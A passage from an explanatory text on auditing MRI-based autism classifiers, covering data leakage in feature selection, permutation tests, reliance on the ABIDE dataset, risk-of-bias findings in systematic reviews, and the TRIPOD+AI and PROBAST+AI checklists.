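Suppose that none of the 19,900 connections is related to autism. Because the team mistakenly used all 120 people to choose the 50 connections, chance differences would still add up, as in the textbook simulation described earlier. If the connections are independent, the best 50 will have a combined *d* of about 4.5, enough for 99 percent accuracy.

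The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the team had chosen the connections properly but scanned all the controls on a different scanner.

| Check | Finds the faulty choice of connections? | Finds the different scanner? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace cases and controls | No | Yes |
| Look for duplicates and relatives | No | No |
| Split by person | No | No |
| Preprocess on training people only | Yes, accuracy falls to about 50% | No |
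| Nested cross-validation | Only if the choice is inside the loops | No |
| Shuffled diagnoses | Only if shuffling comes before the choice | No |
| Background data only | No | Only if the data include scanner or scan date |
| Sealed test set | Only if sealed before the choice | No |
| Intervals | No | No |
| Calibration on the same 120 people | No | No |
| Frozen model at another hospital | Yes | Yes, if both groups there share a scanner |

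The permutation test could make the faulty study look better. If the team shuffles the diagnoses after choosing the connections, the shuffled runs score about 50 percent, so the real score of 98 percent looks highly significant (p = 0.001 with 999 shuffles). If the team shuffles the diagnoses before choosing the connections, each run picks 50 new ones that fit the shuffled diagnoses by chance and scores about as well as the real run, so the p-value is far from significant.

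The supplement to *The Diagnosis of ASD with MRI*, a 2024 review, lists a study by Jafadideh and Asl with 100 percent accuracy in five-fold cross-validation on 48 boys from a single ABIDE site. The researchers selected features by statistical significance, so an auditor would want to know whether they repeated the selection in every round of cross-validation. By comparison, El-Gazzar and colleagues reached 67 percent on 2,085 people from 29 sites.

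Studies with larger samples still need an audit. The supplement includes several studies that used ten-fold cross-validation on the same number of people from ABIDE, 1,035. Two report accuracies of 69 and 72 percent, while another reports 95 percent. An auditor would first check how the 95 percent study chose its pairs of brain regions.

### Where the 93 percent figure comes from

Itahashi and colleagues, in a paper published online in September 2024, took their 93 percent figure for the share of studies that used ABIDE from a 2022 review by Santana and colleagues. Santana and colleagues last searched the literature on 3 April 2020, so the figure is more than six years old. It also covers only studies of resting-state functional scans.

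Santana and colleagues' 55 pooled articles contained 132 separate participant samples, and 123 of these (93 percent) came from ABIDE. That percentage counts samples instead of studies, and some articles contributed many samples because they tested many ABIDE sites one by one. Of the 93 studies in the full review, 79 (85 percent) used ABIDE.

*The diagnosis of ASD with MRI* (Schielen, Pilmeyer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 studies from 2018 to 2022 that used any kind of resting MRI scan. Of the 159 experiments in those studies, 88 percent used ABIDE.

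### External validation and risk of bias in reviews

External validation was rare in both groups of studies that reviewers have examined closely. Santana and colleagues counted five articles with sound methods that tested a model on newly recruited people or on data from another site. Those five contributed 35 samples, so some of them probably tested on left-out ABIDE sites, which is a weaker check than testing on a separate cohort. Itahashi and colleagues cite only four earlier papers that tested an autism classifier on entirely independent data.

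Both reviews used a tool called QUADAS-2 to rate risk of bias, the chance that a flaw in a study distorts its result. For participant selection, Santana and colleagues rated 62 of the 93 studies unclear, 31 high-risk and none low-risk. For the classifier and its validation, they rated 54 unclear or high-risk. In Schielen and colleagues' review, all but two of the 134 studies were unclear in at least one area, often because the paper cited ABIDE without describing which participants it had used.

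Santana and colleagues found that the studies with the vaguest descriptions of their validation had the highest scores, which suggests that unclear ratings reflect more than poor write-ups of sound studies.

| Validation method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation or held-out test set (low risk) | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| Cross-validation, no further details (unclear) | 80.5% | 81.3% |
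| Best of several versions, not tested on separate people (high risk) | 70.1% | 76.6% |

Santana and colleagues suspect that many of the unclear studies belonged in the high-risk group. The comparison is rough because most of the studies used overlapping groups of ABIDE participants. Still, a gap of 8 to 11 points is a reason to distrust a high accuracy when researchers do not explain how they measured it.

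Schielen and colleagues were more optimistic, judging the results from single-site experiments to be close to the 80 percent that others have proposed as a minimum for clinical use. Those experiments had a pooled sensitivity of 79 percent and specificity of 80 percent, compared with 75 and 74 percent for multi-site experiments. Smaller studies also reported higher accuracy, which Schielen and colleagues attributed mainly to larger samples mixing more sites. That is probably part of the explanation, along with the overfitting and selective reporting already discussed.

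In the newest review (September 2026), Onyango and colleagues decided that they could not defend an overall risk rating for each study because they lacked the full text of many eligible reports.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two recent checklists cover most of this audit. The first, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), lists 27 items that a paper on a medical prediction model should report, whether the model uses ordinary regression or machine learning. They include where the data came from, how the researchers divided people between development and evaluation, and how precise the performance estimates are. The list replaces a 2015 version. A paper can satisfy every item and still describe a bad study. For example, the invented hospital team could report plainly that it chose the connections using all 120 people, but the leakage would still make its result worthless.

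PROBAST+AI is about whether to believe the result. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, set 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome and the analysis. Several correspond directly to the checks above:

- Is there evidence that the researchers avoided data leakage when they split the data?
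- If they used cross-validation, did they repeat every step of model development within it?
- Did whoever made the diagnoses do so without using the model's inputs?
- Did the evaluation include calibration?

An auditor using the question about diagnoses would detect a classifier trained on a questionnaire's total score. None of the questions covers a permutation test or a model given only background data, so the auditor has to add those checks.

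*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a 2026 review that used the tool, explains that an evaluation is high-risk overall if any area is high-risk, and low-risk only if every area is low-risk. The invented study would be rated high-risk because of its analysis alone.

### What is known about compliance

The autism studies in the 2022 and 2024 reviews predate both checklists, so they show how researchers reported their work without them. Of the 93 studies in Santana and colleagues' review, 27 gave neither sensitivity nor specificity. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found missing details in prediction-model papers across medicine. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 study of cancer models, describes the same problem under the older TRIPOD checklist, so publishing a checklist evidently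 did not fix reporting by itself.

Incomplete reporting also makes PROBAST+AI hard to use. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of the tool, partly because so many studies did not report their safeguards against leakage, their tuning and their calibration. According to the review, a full assessment with PROBAST+AI would probably have measured mostly what the papers had omitted.

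Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, cites a review of brain-scan models for psychiatric conditions in general. The review rated 83.1 percent of the models at high risk of bias and found that 71.7 percent had inadequate samples. None of the models had a calibration check.
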